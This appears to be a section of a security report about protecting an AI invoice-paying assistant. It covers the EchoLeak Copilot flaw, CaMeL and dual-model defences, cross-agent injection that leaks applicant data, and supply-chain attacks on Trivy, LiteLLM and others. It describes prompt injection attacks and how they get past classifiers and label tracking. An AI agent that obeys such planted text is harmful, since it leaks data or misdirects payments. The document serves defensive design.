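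A guard that can only block may also do harm through its logs. These may contain the mail it checked, including confidential messages that it rightly passed. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang note that leaks from logs, memories and a model's working text each need different protection, so restricting access to the mailbox does not protect copies in the guard's log. The log can also pass hostile text to another model. If the firm uses a model to summarise the week's alarms, that model reads the worst messages the guard has caught, and it may have an administrator's privileges. Storing only message numbers and verdicts avoids both problems, but makes the guard's mistakes harder to investigate.

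### EchoLeak

In June 2025 Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. An outsider could have obtained an organisation's data by sending an email, without the recipient clicking on anything. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* lists the data at risk as Outlook email, OneDrive storage, Office files, SharePoint sites and Teams chat history. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in the database of INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

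Microsoft had a classifier to detect planted instructions, along with other protections, and Aim Security's EchoLeak demonstration got past all of them. The classifier passed a message it should have stopped, but the danger came from Copilot's access to the user's files and from a way for that data to leave. Copilot was therefore about as exposed to that message as it would have been without the classifier. The demonstration doesn't show how many other attacks the classifier stopped.

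Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft took about five months to fix it. Goldman reports that Microsoft attempted a fix in April but discovered related problems in May. Microsoft made the final repair on its own systems, so customers didn't have to do anything, and said that no customers had been affected. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Gruss said that Copilot's default settings had left most organisations at risk until shortly before the disclosure, but that there was no evidence anyone had targeted them.

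Microsoft (2025) described a defence that combines detection with measures that limit the damage when detection fails. Those measures include asking for the user's consent and using fixed rules, instead of a model's judgement, to block known ways of extracting data. In separate guidance, Microsoft advises developers to assume prompt injection will happen and to design systems that contain it.

Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, an advisory published on 7 May 2026, rates a flaw in Copilot's Business Chat as critical. An attacker could have obtained confidential information, but not altered anything, without an account or any action by a user. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw and recorded no exploitation. Like EchoLeak, the flaw put confidential information at risk, but it may have had a different cause, since the advisory attributes it to a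 failure to neutralise special elements in the input and doesn't mention prompt injection.

### A reader with no privileges

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues assume that some hostile text will get past every filter. They argue that once a model has read untrusted text, that text should be unable to trigger any action that matters. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees against prompt injection, so they describe six designs that give up some flexibility to resist it.

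The most relevant to the firm is the dual-model pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. It divides the assistant's work between two models. A privileged model receives the firm's instructions and can request payments, but never reads the mail. A quarantined model reads the mail but can't use any tools. Paying the month's invoices would then work like this:

1. The privileged model receives the instruction to pay the invoices and decides what information it needs.
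2. The quarantined model reads each email separately and extracts that information.
3. A conventional program checks that each answer has the permitted form, such as a supplier number from the firm's list and an amount below a set limit.
4. The privileged model requests the payments from the checked answers.

The fixed form in the third step keeps hostile sentences from reaching the privileged model. A fraudster who controls the quarantined model can still make it return the wrong supplier number or amount. The fraudster can choose which of the 200 listed suppliers the firm pays, but can't add a new one or request a second payment elsewhere.

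Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give a similar example, in which an agent has to find this month's invoices among many files and email them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and outputs only whether it contains an invoice. An attacker can get a hostile file wrongly included in the email, but could have achieved the same by sending a real invoice.

Some tasks need free text, such as passing on a supplier's message. For these, the quarantined model can store the text under a label. The privileged model can specify who should receive the labelled text without seeing it, and a conventional program inserts the text when the message goes out.

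Other designs in the set need only one model. In "plan-then-execute", the agent fixes its list of actions before it reads anything untrusted. If the user asks it to email today's schedule to the boss, hostile text in the calendar can change what the email says but can't change the recipient or add another email. In the "action-selector" design, the model picks from a short list of actions and never sees their results, so hostile text in those results can't reach it.

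The dual-model pattern reduces exposure even though it adds a model. By Manadhata and Wing's measure, an attacker can reach the mailbox as easily as before, but the emails now go to a model with almost no privileges. Chrome's monitor is an example, and Google Cloud describes it as an isolated, highly trusted model partly inspired by CaMeL.

### Tracking where data came from

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), from Google DeepMind and elsewhere, introduces CaMeL, which combines the dual-model pattern with a record of where every piece of data came from. Willison (2025) welcomed it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, after what he called alarmingly little progress in two and a half years.

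The privileged model turns the user's request into a short computer program before anything reads untrusted data. An interpreter then runs the program, calling the quarantined model to process any outside text. The interpreter labels each value with its source, and anything computed from that value inherits the label. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the operator's policy. The firm's policy might allow an account number into a payment order only if it came from the supplier records. If the number came from an email, the interpreter refuses the payment, however convincing the email was.

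*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) credits CaMeL with stopping nearly all prompt injection in AgentDojo while completing a comparable number of tasks. AgentDojo is a set of simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks, some with planted text. Later tests confirmed the protection but found a much larger drop in the number of tasks completed.

*SecureClaw* (2026) tested an adapted version of CaMeL on AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks (30%). *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested undefended agents on the same 97 tasks. They completed between 73% and 89% with four of the five models, and 23% with the weakest. The two papers used different set-ups, so comparing their results gives only a rough idea of how much CaMeL reduces task completion.

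Garby and colleagues separated the loss in task completion caused by CaMeL's policy checks from the loss caused by the rest of its design. They ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, with two models. It completed 67% of the tasks with one model and 71% with the other when the policy checks were off, and 37.5% with either model when they were on.

In the same tests, attacks succeeded in 5 of the 622 attacked runs that finished with the policy checks off, and in none of the 588 that finished with them on. Most of the protection in this test therefore came from keeping the planner away from untrusted text. The checks lowered the attack success rate from 0.8% to zero, but they also cut the number of completed tasks by almost half. However, the attacks were fixed in advance, and in two thirds of the pairings of task and attack, the planned program would never have used the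 tool that the attack needed. The checks could prevent more attacks if an attacker chose the pairings.

Tasks fail under CaMeL for two main reasons. The planner has to write its program before it sees any data, so it can't add a step that the data turn out to require. The policy also forbids some things that users want, such as reading a bill from a file and paying it. A firm that pays invoices has less trouble with planning, because the steps are nearly the same every time, but the policy would affect it constantly.

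Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter could miss some dependencies when tracking data, so a value might keep a safe label even though secret or untrusted data had influenced it. They built an alternative whose interpreter comes with a computer-checked proof that labels propagate correctly. Its agent can also "endorse" an untrusted value, and auditors can find each place where it does so. With its protection always on, this agent completed 65% to 75% of the banking tasks, depending on the model, and resisted the attack in all but 2 of 1,296 attacked runs.

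That kind of proof is relevant to Saltzer and Schroeder's case for simple mechanisms. Unlike a guard model, an interpreter is an ordinary program that people can inspect and prove things about. It can enforce the firm's rules without recognising hostile text. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (May 2026) announced a related system, FIDES, for developers who use Microsoft's agent software. According to Microsoft, most agents in use rely on a defensive prompt or a handmade list of permitted items, neither of which gives dependable results.

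### Agents that are secure only on their own

CaMeL protects one agent, but firms increasingly link several. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested whether a system is secure if each agent in it uses CaMeL. Their test system had a coordinating agent, an agent that read a database and an agent that sent messages. The user asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. Planted text in the database led the messaging agent to also email the applicants' details to an outsider.

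The database agent and the coordinator had both treated the text as untrusted data. But the coordinator included its summary in the request it sent to the messaging agent without keeping that label, and the messaging agent treated the whole request as an instruction from its user. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that in any hierarchy of two or more agents where one can read untrusted data and agents can include what they have read in their requests, some user request will allow that data to shape an agent's plan.

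The proposed remedy gives each request two channels. One carries instructions, which must not depend on anything a tool has returned. The other carries data, which keeps its labels and is hidden from the receiving agent's planner. The comparison of designs used a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacked cases for each of five models.

| Design | Attacks that succeeded, average of five models | Highest rate for any model |
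|---|---|---|
| No CaMeL | 12.9% | 36.1% |
| CaMeL in each agent | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| CaMeL with two channels | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Very few attacks succeeded when each agent had its own CaMeL, and all of those crossed from one agent to another. Securing each agent separately therefore still removed most of the risk in this test. One model, GPT-5.5, resisted every attack even without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this doesn't show general immunity, because the attacks didn't adapt to the model.

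Adding the second channel to agents that already use CaMeL lowers their task completion rate only slightly. On a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks, giving each agent CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and adding the second channel lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the drops were 13.4 and 0.85 points, so the loss may shrink as models improve.

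The firm could recreate the same weakness with its safety components. If the guard summarizes each email and the summary becomes part of the assistant's instructions, hostile text in an email can reach the assistant as a trusted request. It would be safer for the guard to return only its verdict and for the quarantined model to handle the mail.

### An invoice is itself a request for money

Fixing the plan in advance protects the choice of actions but not the values that go into them. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) shows how this limit affects agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The planner writes a program in advance to cover many possible situations, with about 40 branches compared with four in a typical AgentDojo plan. False information on the screen can't add a branch, but it can steer the agent into the wrong one. The design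 kept up to 57% of the performance that leading models achieve without such protection.

Policies that work for payments are hard to apply to a computer-use agent, because a click has no fixed meaning. The system in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) instead checks what the agent sends over the network against limits set in advance for each branch. It also uses two models, and it blocked 1,289 of 1,312 attacks in four published sets of tests.

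The payment firm faces a simpler form of this problem. Both attacks that succeeded against Garby and colleagues' agent involved a task in which the user asked the agent to read a file and pay as the file directed. The attacker had replaced the file with a false payment request. The agent followed its plan exactly, and the labels could not distinguish a false bill from a real one because both would come from the same untrusted file. CaMeL's designers do not count this case among the threats it is meant to stop.

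Every invoice asks for money, so the firm faces this situation every day. A plausible bill with a false account number may be enough for a fraudster, without any planted instructions for a model. Quarantine limits such a bill to requesting its own payment, but someone still has to decide whether the bill is genuine.

For known suppliers, the firm can settle the most dangerous part of that question with a rule. The payment program takes account numbers only from the supplier records, and only a person who has phoned the supplier may change those records. A false invoice in a real supplier's name could still make the firm overpay that supplier, but the money would not reach the fraudster.

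## What has happened when protective software failed or was attacked?

A guard model comes with ordinary software that opens attachments, carries text between models, holds keys and installs updates. Older security tools have the same parts and have been in use for decades, so their failures are much better documented than those of AI guards.

### Antivirus as a way in

Antivirus software opens files before the user does and checks them for malware. It has to read files in many formats, including deliberately damaged ones, and it usually has wide powers over the computer so that it can remove malware. A bug in the code that opens files can give those powers to whoever sent the file.

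Tavis Ormandy, a security researcher at Google, found many such mistakes in the 2010s, in products from companies including Sophos, ESET, Kaspersky and Trend Micro. His best-known report, for Google's bug-hunting team Project Zero, covered flaws in products from Symantec, which also sold antivirus software under the Norton brand. Ormandy (2016) wrote that the flaws could be exploited without any action by the user, that they affected the default settings, and that the software ran at the highest privilege available. On some Windows machines, the faulty code ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Fortune (2016) reported that an email could be enough to take over a computer even if nobody opened it.

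All of Symantec's products used the same core engine, so the flaws affected 17 business products and eight Norton ones. The list in eWeek includes software for laptops, email systems and document servers. An office with Norton on its laptops and Symantec on its mail server had the same engine in both places, which is equivalent to running one software version in both channels of the motor controller. Ormandy warned that malware could use the flaws to spread by itself through a whole company.

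Project Zero gives a manufacturer 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. Ormandy's report came out the same day as Symantec's advisory. The report describes what attackers could have done, but doesn't show that anyone did it.

A hostile attachment is normally harmless until somebody opens it, but an antivirus scanner opens every attachment, which gives an attacker a way to break in through the scanner. Suppose an office receives 1,000 hostile attachments a year, staff open 3% of them, and antivirus stops 90% of those, preventing 27 infected laptops. If a break-in through the scanner would do as much damage as 500 infected laptops, the office is worse off with antivirus if the yearly chance of a break-in exceeds 27 ÷ 500, or 5.4%. If the scanner had so few privileges that a break-in did only as much damage as five infected laptops, the office would be better off with antivirus even if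 somebody broke in five times a year.

In 2017, Project Zero found a serious flaw in the engine of Microsoft's antivirus. The next year, Microsoft made the antivirus able to open files in a sandbox, an isolated process with few permissions.

### A scanner that could read the publisher's keys

Trivy, a free tool maintained by Aqua Security, checks software for known vulnerabilities. Many developers run it in their build pipelines, the automated steps that test, assemble and publish a program. A scanner only needs to read the program, but the pipeline often also holds the credentials for publishing it.

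In late February 2026, attackers obtained a privileged credential from Trivy's pipeline. The Trivy team disclosed this on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but Aqua Security acknowledges in *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) that the replacement was incomplete. According to the entry for CVE-2026-33634 in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, the team also didn't revoke all the old credentials at once. For a few days, an attacker who still had a working credential could have used it to collect the new ones.

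On 19 March the attackers published a malicious version of Trivy. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels of a component that runs Trivy in pipelines, so developers who requested an old, trusted version received malware. The malware collected passwords and keys. The real scan still ran, so developers saw the results they expected. Testing whether the scanner still found vulnerabilities would not have revealed the theft.

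The Trivy team contained the attack in about three hours, but the attackers got back in and published two more malicious versions on 22 March. Four days later CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added the compromise to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities and set a 9 April deadline for action.

Aqua Security found no sign that the attack had reached its commercial products. It builds them on separate systems with separate credentials, and it adopts new Trivy code only after a delay and a security review.

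### How LiteLLM passed the malware on

LiteLLM is a gateway that takes an application's requests in one format and forwards them to any of more than 100 models, so it needs the user's keys for each provider. Its developers ran Trivy in their pipeline, and on 24 March attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public library of Python software. These versions searched for cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026).

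*Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, gives three reasons why a scanner could expose the credentials for publishing releases. All the pipeline's steps shared one environment. The credentials were kept there permanently, although the pipeline could have requested short-lived ones for each release. The pipeline also accepted new versions of the scanner, Trivy, automatically. Any one of these would have been much less dangerous without the others. A malicious scanner with no credentials to steal could have given false results, but it couldn't have published anything.

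LiteLLM says its malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts the exposure at 2 hours and 32 minutes and counts more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's longer figure fits that count better. People normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, so 40 minutes would account for only 68,000 downloads even if every installation fetched the newest version. Over 152 minutes, one would expect about 258,000 installations, which means a little under half fetched the newest version without requesting a particular one.

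Users who had specified which version to install were safe. Those who ran LiteLLM's official container image, which packages the gateway with everything it needs, were also safe because the image specified the exact version of each component.

PyPI recommends a "cooldown", a setting that rejects any release less than, for example, three days old. This would have stopped both malicious versions of LiteLLM, since PyPI blocked them within hours. But a cooldown also delays urgent fixes unless a separate process lets them through. That process may become more important if attackers can now use AI agents to turn a published fix into a working attack before users have installed it, as LiteLLM argued when it announced a private channel for its most serious fixes.

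### How far the damage spread

The European Commission was among the organisations running the malicious Trivy, which it had received through normal updates. CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, concluded with high confidence that attackers used it to obtain a key to the Commission's Amazon cloud account on 19 March. The Commission's security staff received the first alerts five days later. By then the attackers had copied about 92 gigabytes of compressed data, which an extortion group later published.

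The data came from websites belonging to as many as 71 clients of the Commission's hosting service, at least 29 of them other EU bodies. It included names, email addresses and some messages that members of the public had sent. The attackers didn't alter any websites or take them offline, so the only damage was to confidentiality. The stolen key could also have given access to other Commission accounts, but CERT-EU found no sign that anyone had used it this way.

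The damage from the LiteLLM attack is harder to measure. Mercor, which supplies training data to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, confirmed a breach linked to the attack and said it was "one of thousands of companies" affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). An extortion group claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, but Mercor did not confirm this. The OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) gives a figure of more than 2,500 organisations, but the entry is a machine-written summary with no definition of "affected". An organisation could also have installed a malicious version without losing anything valuable.

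The attack alternated between breaches of confidentiality and integrity. The attackers stole Trivy's credentials and used them to corrupt Trivy, then stole LiteLLM's credentials through the corrupted Trivy and used those to corrupt LiteLLM. In the terms used for voting models, each compromise could spread to the next component, and no step required a second component to fail.

### LiteLLM's second compromise

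After March, LiteLLM separated the steps of its pipeline and began replacing permanent credentials with short-lived ones. It still published another malicious release on 21 October 2026, and this time no scanner was involved.

The cause was an experimental platform that LiteLLM used to run AI agents. In May somebody had accidentally published a file containing the platform's master key. According to Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, the company quickly noticed and removed the file but never revoked the key. So that the agents could propose code changes, the platform held a credential belonging to an owner of LiteLLM's entire account on GitHub, where the company stores its code. Anyone who found the old key could therefore take control of everything in that account.

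LiteLLM normally required two approvals for a release, one of them from an account tied to a physical device in its office. That week it had relaxed the rule to let any two engineers approve, so it could publish fixes faster. The attacker had stolen two engineers' credentials and used both. Jensen and Wang point out that the original rule might not have helped, because anyone with the owner's credential could have switched it off.

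A two-key rule can protect no better than the controls on who can override it. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of stealing each of two engineers' credentials and a 1% chance of stealing those of the owner, who can override the rule. If the thefts are independent, the attacker gets both engineers' credentials 0.25% of the time. The owner's override raises the chance of a malicious release to about 1.25%, so it accounts for four fifths of the risk. Requiring a third engineer would reduce only the remaining fifth.

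The approval requirement did make the attack easier to notice. The attacker first tried to change the release process through the normal route, couldn't get the change approved, and had to override the restrictions openly. LiteLLM learned of the malicious release about 80 minutes after it appeared, and PyPI blocked it within another half hour.

By then people had downloaded it about 49,000 times, according to the security company Wiz, cited in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Within about four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. Criminals use such credentials to run models at the victim's expense. As of late October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

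### An update that stopped 8.5 million computers

CrowdStrike's Falcon software monitors computers for signs of attack. On Windows, part of it runs in the kernel and starts early, which makes it hard for malware to avoid or switch off. Running in the kernel also means that a crash in that part of Falcon crashes the whole computer.

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent its Windows customers a small file of new detection rules. The company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis*, published that August, explains that the rules used 21 inputs while the installed software, Falcon, supplied 20. When Falcon looked for the missing input, it read memory it shouldn't have, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's automated check for such files was also written for 21 inputs, so it approved this one.

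The failure did not involve an attacker. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the affected computers crashed every time they started, before they could receive the correction, so people had to repair them one at a time. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million devices had crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The affected devices included computers at airlines, banks and hospitals. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights. The insurance company Parametrix estimated that the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion.

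Falcon let cautious customers stay a version or two behind on the main software, but that setting did not cover the rule files, which CrowdStrike sent to everyone at once because new attacks need a quick response. If it had sent the faulty file to 1% of the machines first and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The other 99% would have gone without the new rules for that hour. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases and given customers more control over them.

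AI gateways have had smaller accidents of this kind. In April 2026, a LiteLLM gateway could freeze for a minute or two when its database stopped responding, and the software supervising it then classified it as dead and shut it down. In September, one customer's gateways ran out of memory and thousands of requests failed. LiteLLM traced this to a change that passed records of failed requests through a function that hides credentials to prevent leaks. The function copied more than it needed to, so a record roughly doubled in size with every retry.

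### What several antivirus engines catch

Those failures have to be weighed against what protective software prevents. Antivirus offers unusually good evidence on this because dozens of companies make competing engines, and researchers can test the same file with all of them.

Ilir Gashi of City University London and three colleagues compared pairs of antivirus engines with single engines in *An Experimental Study of Diversity with Off-The-Shelf AntiVirus Engines* (2009). They used 1,599 malware samples that honeypots, which are computers set up to attract attacks, had collected over 178 days. They submitted each sample to 32 engines through VirusTotal, a public service that runs many engines on a file. They counted a pair as successful if either engine recognised the sample, and found that pairs detected significantly more samples than single engines.

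*Diversity for Security* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) analysed the same samples further, looking at larger groups of engines and at how long a computer stays at risk. An engine that misses a new sample may recognise it days later, once its maker has updated it. A second engine can shorten the wait, because the computer is protected as soon as either engine recognises the sample. Gashi and others repeated the experiment with 42 engines and samples from August 2012, and their results were broadly consistent with the earlier ones.

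*CloudAV* (Oberheide, Cooke and Jahanian, 2008) combined ten antivirus engines with two tools that monitor how a program behaves. It detected 98% of 7,220 malware samples collected over a year, and its coverage of recent malware was 35% better than a single engine's. A second company's engine helps most with the newest samples, which a single engine is most likely to miss.

CloudAV ran its twelve tools in a central service instead of on every computer. A small program on each computer sent files to the service, where the engines worked in separate virtual machines. Ten engines on one laptop would give a hostile file ten chances to take over the laptop, whereas a file that broke into a CloudAV engine would gain control of an isolated machine that the operators could discard. Users lost some confidentiality because their files had to leave their computers.

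These studies measure only part of what a buyer needs to know. The City University samples were all malicious, so the experiments couldn't measure false alarms, which become more common when any single engine can raise an alarm. Honeypots mostly collect malware that spreads indiscriminately, rather than files prepared for one victim. An attacker can also buy the popular engines and keep changing a file until none of them detects it. And VirusTotal runs only part of each product, so a product that missed a file there might have stopped it on a real computer by detecting its behavior.

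### Why incidents give no failure rate

The detection studies are measurements, but the incidents are cases that made the news, so the two can't be weighed against each other directly. An antivirus engine that blocks malware for ten years gets no coverage, while one serious flaw in it makes headlines. LiteLLM appears here because attackers compromised it twice in a year, so its record can't represent gateways in general.

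The number of public incidents is not enough to work out how often security tools are compromised. Suppose there are 1,000 widely used tools and each has a 0.5% chance per year of a serious compromise. In ten years there would be about 50 compromises, enough to make protective software look hopeless, even though any one tool would avoid a serious compromise in 199 years out of 200. There would also be about 50 public incidents if the yearly chance were ten times higher, at 5%, and nine in ten compromises never became public.

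These incidents show that a scanner can expose publishing credentials and that a file of rules can halt an airline's operations. They don't show how often such failures happen or how many attacks the same tools stopped in the meantime. Measuring that would require records that companies rarely publish.

### The monoculture debate

CrowdStrike's outage revived an older argument about relying on a single product. In *CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly* (2003), Dan Geer and six other security specialists warned that Microsoft's dominance had made the world's computers a monoculture, so the same attack could bring them all down. Worms had just spread through Windows machines around the world within hours or days. The paper suggested that no operating system should run on more than half of the computers in a government or a critical industry. A trade association that included Microsoft's competitors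 published the paper, which may explain its focus on Microsoft but doesn't affect its logic.

Whether this kind of diversity helps depends on how an organisation uses it. Suppose each of two security products has an independent 2% chance per year of sending out an update that crashes every computer running that product.

| Arrangement | Chance that some computers crash | Chance that all crash | Average share that crash |
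|---|---|---|---|
| One product on every computer | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Each product on half the computers | 3.96% | 0.04% | 2% |
| Both products on every computer | 3.96% | 3.96% | 3.96% |

Splitting the computers between two products makes bad days twice as common, but a bad update almost never stops every computer. This is a large gain for an airline that can keep flying with half its machines. Installing both products on every computer may catch more malware, but it nearly doubles the downtime. Geer and colleagues argued for splitting the computers, as in the middle row. A firm that adds a second guard to every payment is doing the equivalent of installing both products everywhere, as in the bottom row.

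If every computer can reach the same secret, the split also brings back the motor controller's trade-off between sabotage and spying.

Ken Birman and Fred Schneider, computer scientists at Cornell University, thought the case against monoculture was oversimplified. In *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009) they divided attacks by what they exploit. Some exploit badly chosen settings. Uniformity helps against these, because a company can learn to configure one system well and apply the same settings everywhere. Others exploit mistakes in the software itself. Diversity helps against those, and a company can get it without buying from several suppliers, because an operating system can arrange its memory differently on each computer so that an attack prepared for one fails on another. The remaining attacks abuse trust, for example by using a stolen password or a program that people believe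 is genuine. Diversity does little against these, and Birman and Schneider expected attackers to move towards them as the other kinds became harder.

The 2026 attacks fit that prediction well. Developers trusted Trivy, and their pipelines ran whatever arrived under its name. A scanner from another company would have protected LiteLLM only if attackers had not compromised that scanner instead. Running both scanners in the same pipeline would have increased the risk, because a compromise of either could have exposed the publishing credentials.

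### What carries over to guards and gateways

The Symantec flaws are a poor comparison for planted text that deceives a guard model, because such text changes what the model writes but doesn't by itself give the sender control of the computer. However, invoices usually arrive as attachments, which a conventional program has to open before any model can read the text. That program carries the same risk as antivirus software, so the payment firm should run it in a sandbox with no access to the mailbox or the payment key.

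Symantec could also repair its engine with an update, which removed those particular flaws for customers who installed it. There is no comparable fix for a model's tendency to follow planted text, and retraining may move the mistakes somewhere else. The gains from pairing antivirus engines may not carry over to AI models either. Rival antivirus companies can each have samples and detection methods that the others lack, whereas Yang's monitors and the models that Kim and colleagues compared made many of the same mistakes.

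Gateways, by contrast, are in much the same position as Trivy. Suppose the firm rents its three voting models from different suppliers but reaches them all through one gateway. The gateway holds all three keys and relays all three verdicts, so an attacker who controls it can change the verdicts without compromising any of the models. If the firm instead connects to each supplier separately, and each connection has an independent 2% chance of being compromised in a year, the chance that an attacker controls a majority is 3 × 0.02² − 2 × 0.02³, or about 0.12%. A single gateway with the same 2% chance of compromise makes that risk about 17 times as high.

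On average, the firm loses the same number of keys under either arrangement. With separate connections, it is more likely to lose at least one key but very unlikely to lose all three. A gateway makes it easy to cap spending and cancel keys quickly, which limits the harm from a theft. A firm that wants those benefits can use the gateway for ordinary work and keep votes on payments off it.

Guards can expose secrets without any attacker. In March 2026, a week before its first compromise, LiteLLM found that its logs of guards' decisions could contain users' keys in plain text. This happened when a customer-written guard returned the whole request along with its decision. Administrators who could see spending records could read the keys, as could anyone with access to the system's diagnostic data. The guard itself worked correctly. As with EchoLeak, the exposure came from where the surrounding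 system allowed data to go.

An accident like CrowdStrike's could happen with any guard that its provider can change without asking. When a provider replaces the model behind a rented guard, every customer may get the new one on the same day, and if it rejects ordinary invoices, payments would stop at all of them. The firm can ask for a fixed version and test each new one on a few hundred old invoices before switching. It also has to decide in advance what happens when the guard doesn't respond. Holding payments is the better choice for this firm, because suppliers may get their money a day late, but letting payments through would allow anyone who can crash the guard to bypass it. A hospital that uses a guard on requests for patients' records might reasonably let a doctor override it.

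## How can several machines share the work without each exposing the secret?

The operator of a service can try to keep intruders out of every machine, or design the service so that a few break-ins do little harm. Deswarte, Blain and Fabre (1991), in *Intrusion Tolerance in Distributed Computing Systems*, call a system intrusion-tolerant if an intrusion into one part of it does not endanger confidentiality, integrity or availability. They count dishonest administrators as intruders.

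Most redundant designs share the work among machines but don't keep the secret safe on each one. In *Basic aspects in redundancy-based intrusion tolerance*, Di Giandomenico and Masetti write that outvoting compromised components mainly preserves integrity and availability, and they leave confidentiality out of their framework. They are right about voting, but other ways of dividing work among machines can also protect secrets, though these suit keys and files better than models.

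### Four replicas to survive one intruder

Byzantine fault tolerance is a family of methods for keeping a replicated service correct even if some replicas behave arbitrarily, for example by sending different answers to different users. The name comes from a 1982 paper about Byzantine generals who must agree on a plan even though some are traitors. The usual methods need 3f + 1 replicas to tolerate f corrupted ones, so tolerating one takes four replicas and tolerating two takes seven.

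A simple majority of honest replicas isn't enough, because messages can arrive late. Suppose the firm keeps its supplier records on n replicas, of which up to f may be faulty. The faulty ones may never answer, so a user can't wait for more than n − f replies. But the f missing replies may be from honest replicas with slow connections, in which case f of the replies received could be false and only n − 2f true. The true replies outnumber the false ones only if n − 2f > f, so n has to be at least 3f + 1.

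Each replica carries out every request, so each one holds the supplier records. Extra replicas therefore help integrity but hurt confidentiality, as Yin, Martin and colleagues (2003) point out in *Separating Agreement from Execution for Byzantine Fault Tolerant Services*. If an attacker has an independent 10% chance of controlling each replica, four replicas give a 5.2% chance of an integrity breach and a 34% chance of a leak. With seven replicas, those chances are 2.6% and 52%.

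If the replicas only store the records, the firm can encrypt the records first, but a replica that has to check an invoice against them normally needs to read them.

### A key in three pieces

Shamir (1979) observes in *How to Share a Secret* that a key is most secure in a single well-guarded location, but one accident there could destroy it. Extra copies solve that problem but increase the danger of a breach. Shamir's method instead divides a secret into n pieces, so that any k of them are enough to recover it but any k − 1 reveal nothing about it.

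Suppose the secret is 5, and the firm wants to split it into three pieces so that any two are enough to recover it. It uses only the whole numbers from 0 to 12, replacing any larger result with its remainder after division by 13. It picks a random slope from the same range, say 3, and calculates three points on the line 5 + 3x.

| Piece | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 + 3 × 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 5 + 3 × 2 | 11 |
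| 3 | 5 + 3 × 3 = 14, remainder 1 | 1 |

Two points determine a line, so someone with pieces 1 and 2 can see that the value rises by 3 at each step and subtract 3 from 8 to get the secret, 5. Someone with only piece 1 knows just that the secret plus the slope leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 13. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 8, and if it were 12, the slope would be 9. Each of the 13 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and all slopes were equally likely, so piece 1 alone reveals nothing about the secret. Real schemes replace 13 with a much larger prime number, and use a curve instead of a line when recovery should take more than two pieces.

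If a thief has a 10% chance of getting into each of three places, the thief has a 27.1% chance of getting the key when each place holds a full copy, but only a 2.8% chance when each holds one piece and two pieces are needed. A divided key is easier to lose than a copied one, because the firm loses it if accidents destroy two pieces, whereas it loses a copied key only if they destroy all three copies. If each place has a 10% chance of an accident, the firm has a 2.8% chance of losing a divided key and a 0.1% chance of losing a copied one. Keeping the whole key in a single place is worse than dividing it on both counts, with a 10% chance of theft and a 10% chance of loss.

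The firm can also draw a new random line through the same secret and replace all the pieces. A thief who stole one old piece can't combine it with a new one.

Shamir gives the example of a company that lets any three executives sign a cheque by inserting their cards in a machine. The machine rebuilds the key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. An attacker who controls the machine while it holds the key can steal the key. Threshold signatures, which Yin and colleagues use in their system, avoid this risk. Each holder signs with one piece of the key, and a program combines the partial signatures into a complete one without rebuilding the key.

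This would remove a weakness in the voting version of the payment assistant, where the program that counts the verdicts holds the payment key. A small program beside each model could instead hold one piece of the key and sign an order only when its model approves. An attacker who took over the counting program would find no key there and would still need two of the three signatures to pay anyone. The bank would have to accept a type of signature that works with a split key.

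### Fragments at separate sites

*Fragmentation-Redundancy-Scattering* describes a technique for protecting whole files. A system cuts each sensitive file into fragments, makes several copies of each fragment and spreads the copies over different sites. An intruder at one site finds only unrelated fragments, and the system can use the copies to recover a file if some fragments disappear. Deswarte and colleagues built a working file server on this principle.

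The same team designed a login service that no single administrator can subvert. Each site has its own administrator and its own data for recognising users. The sites decide separately whether to admit someone, then exchange decisions and follow the majority, so a dishonest administrator would have to persuade most of the others to collude.

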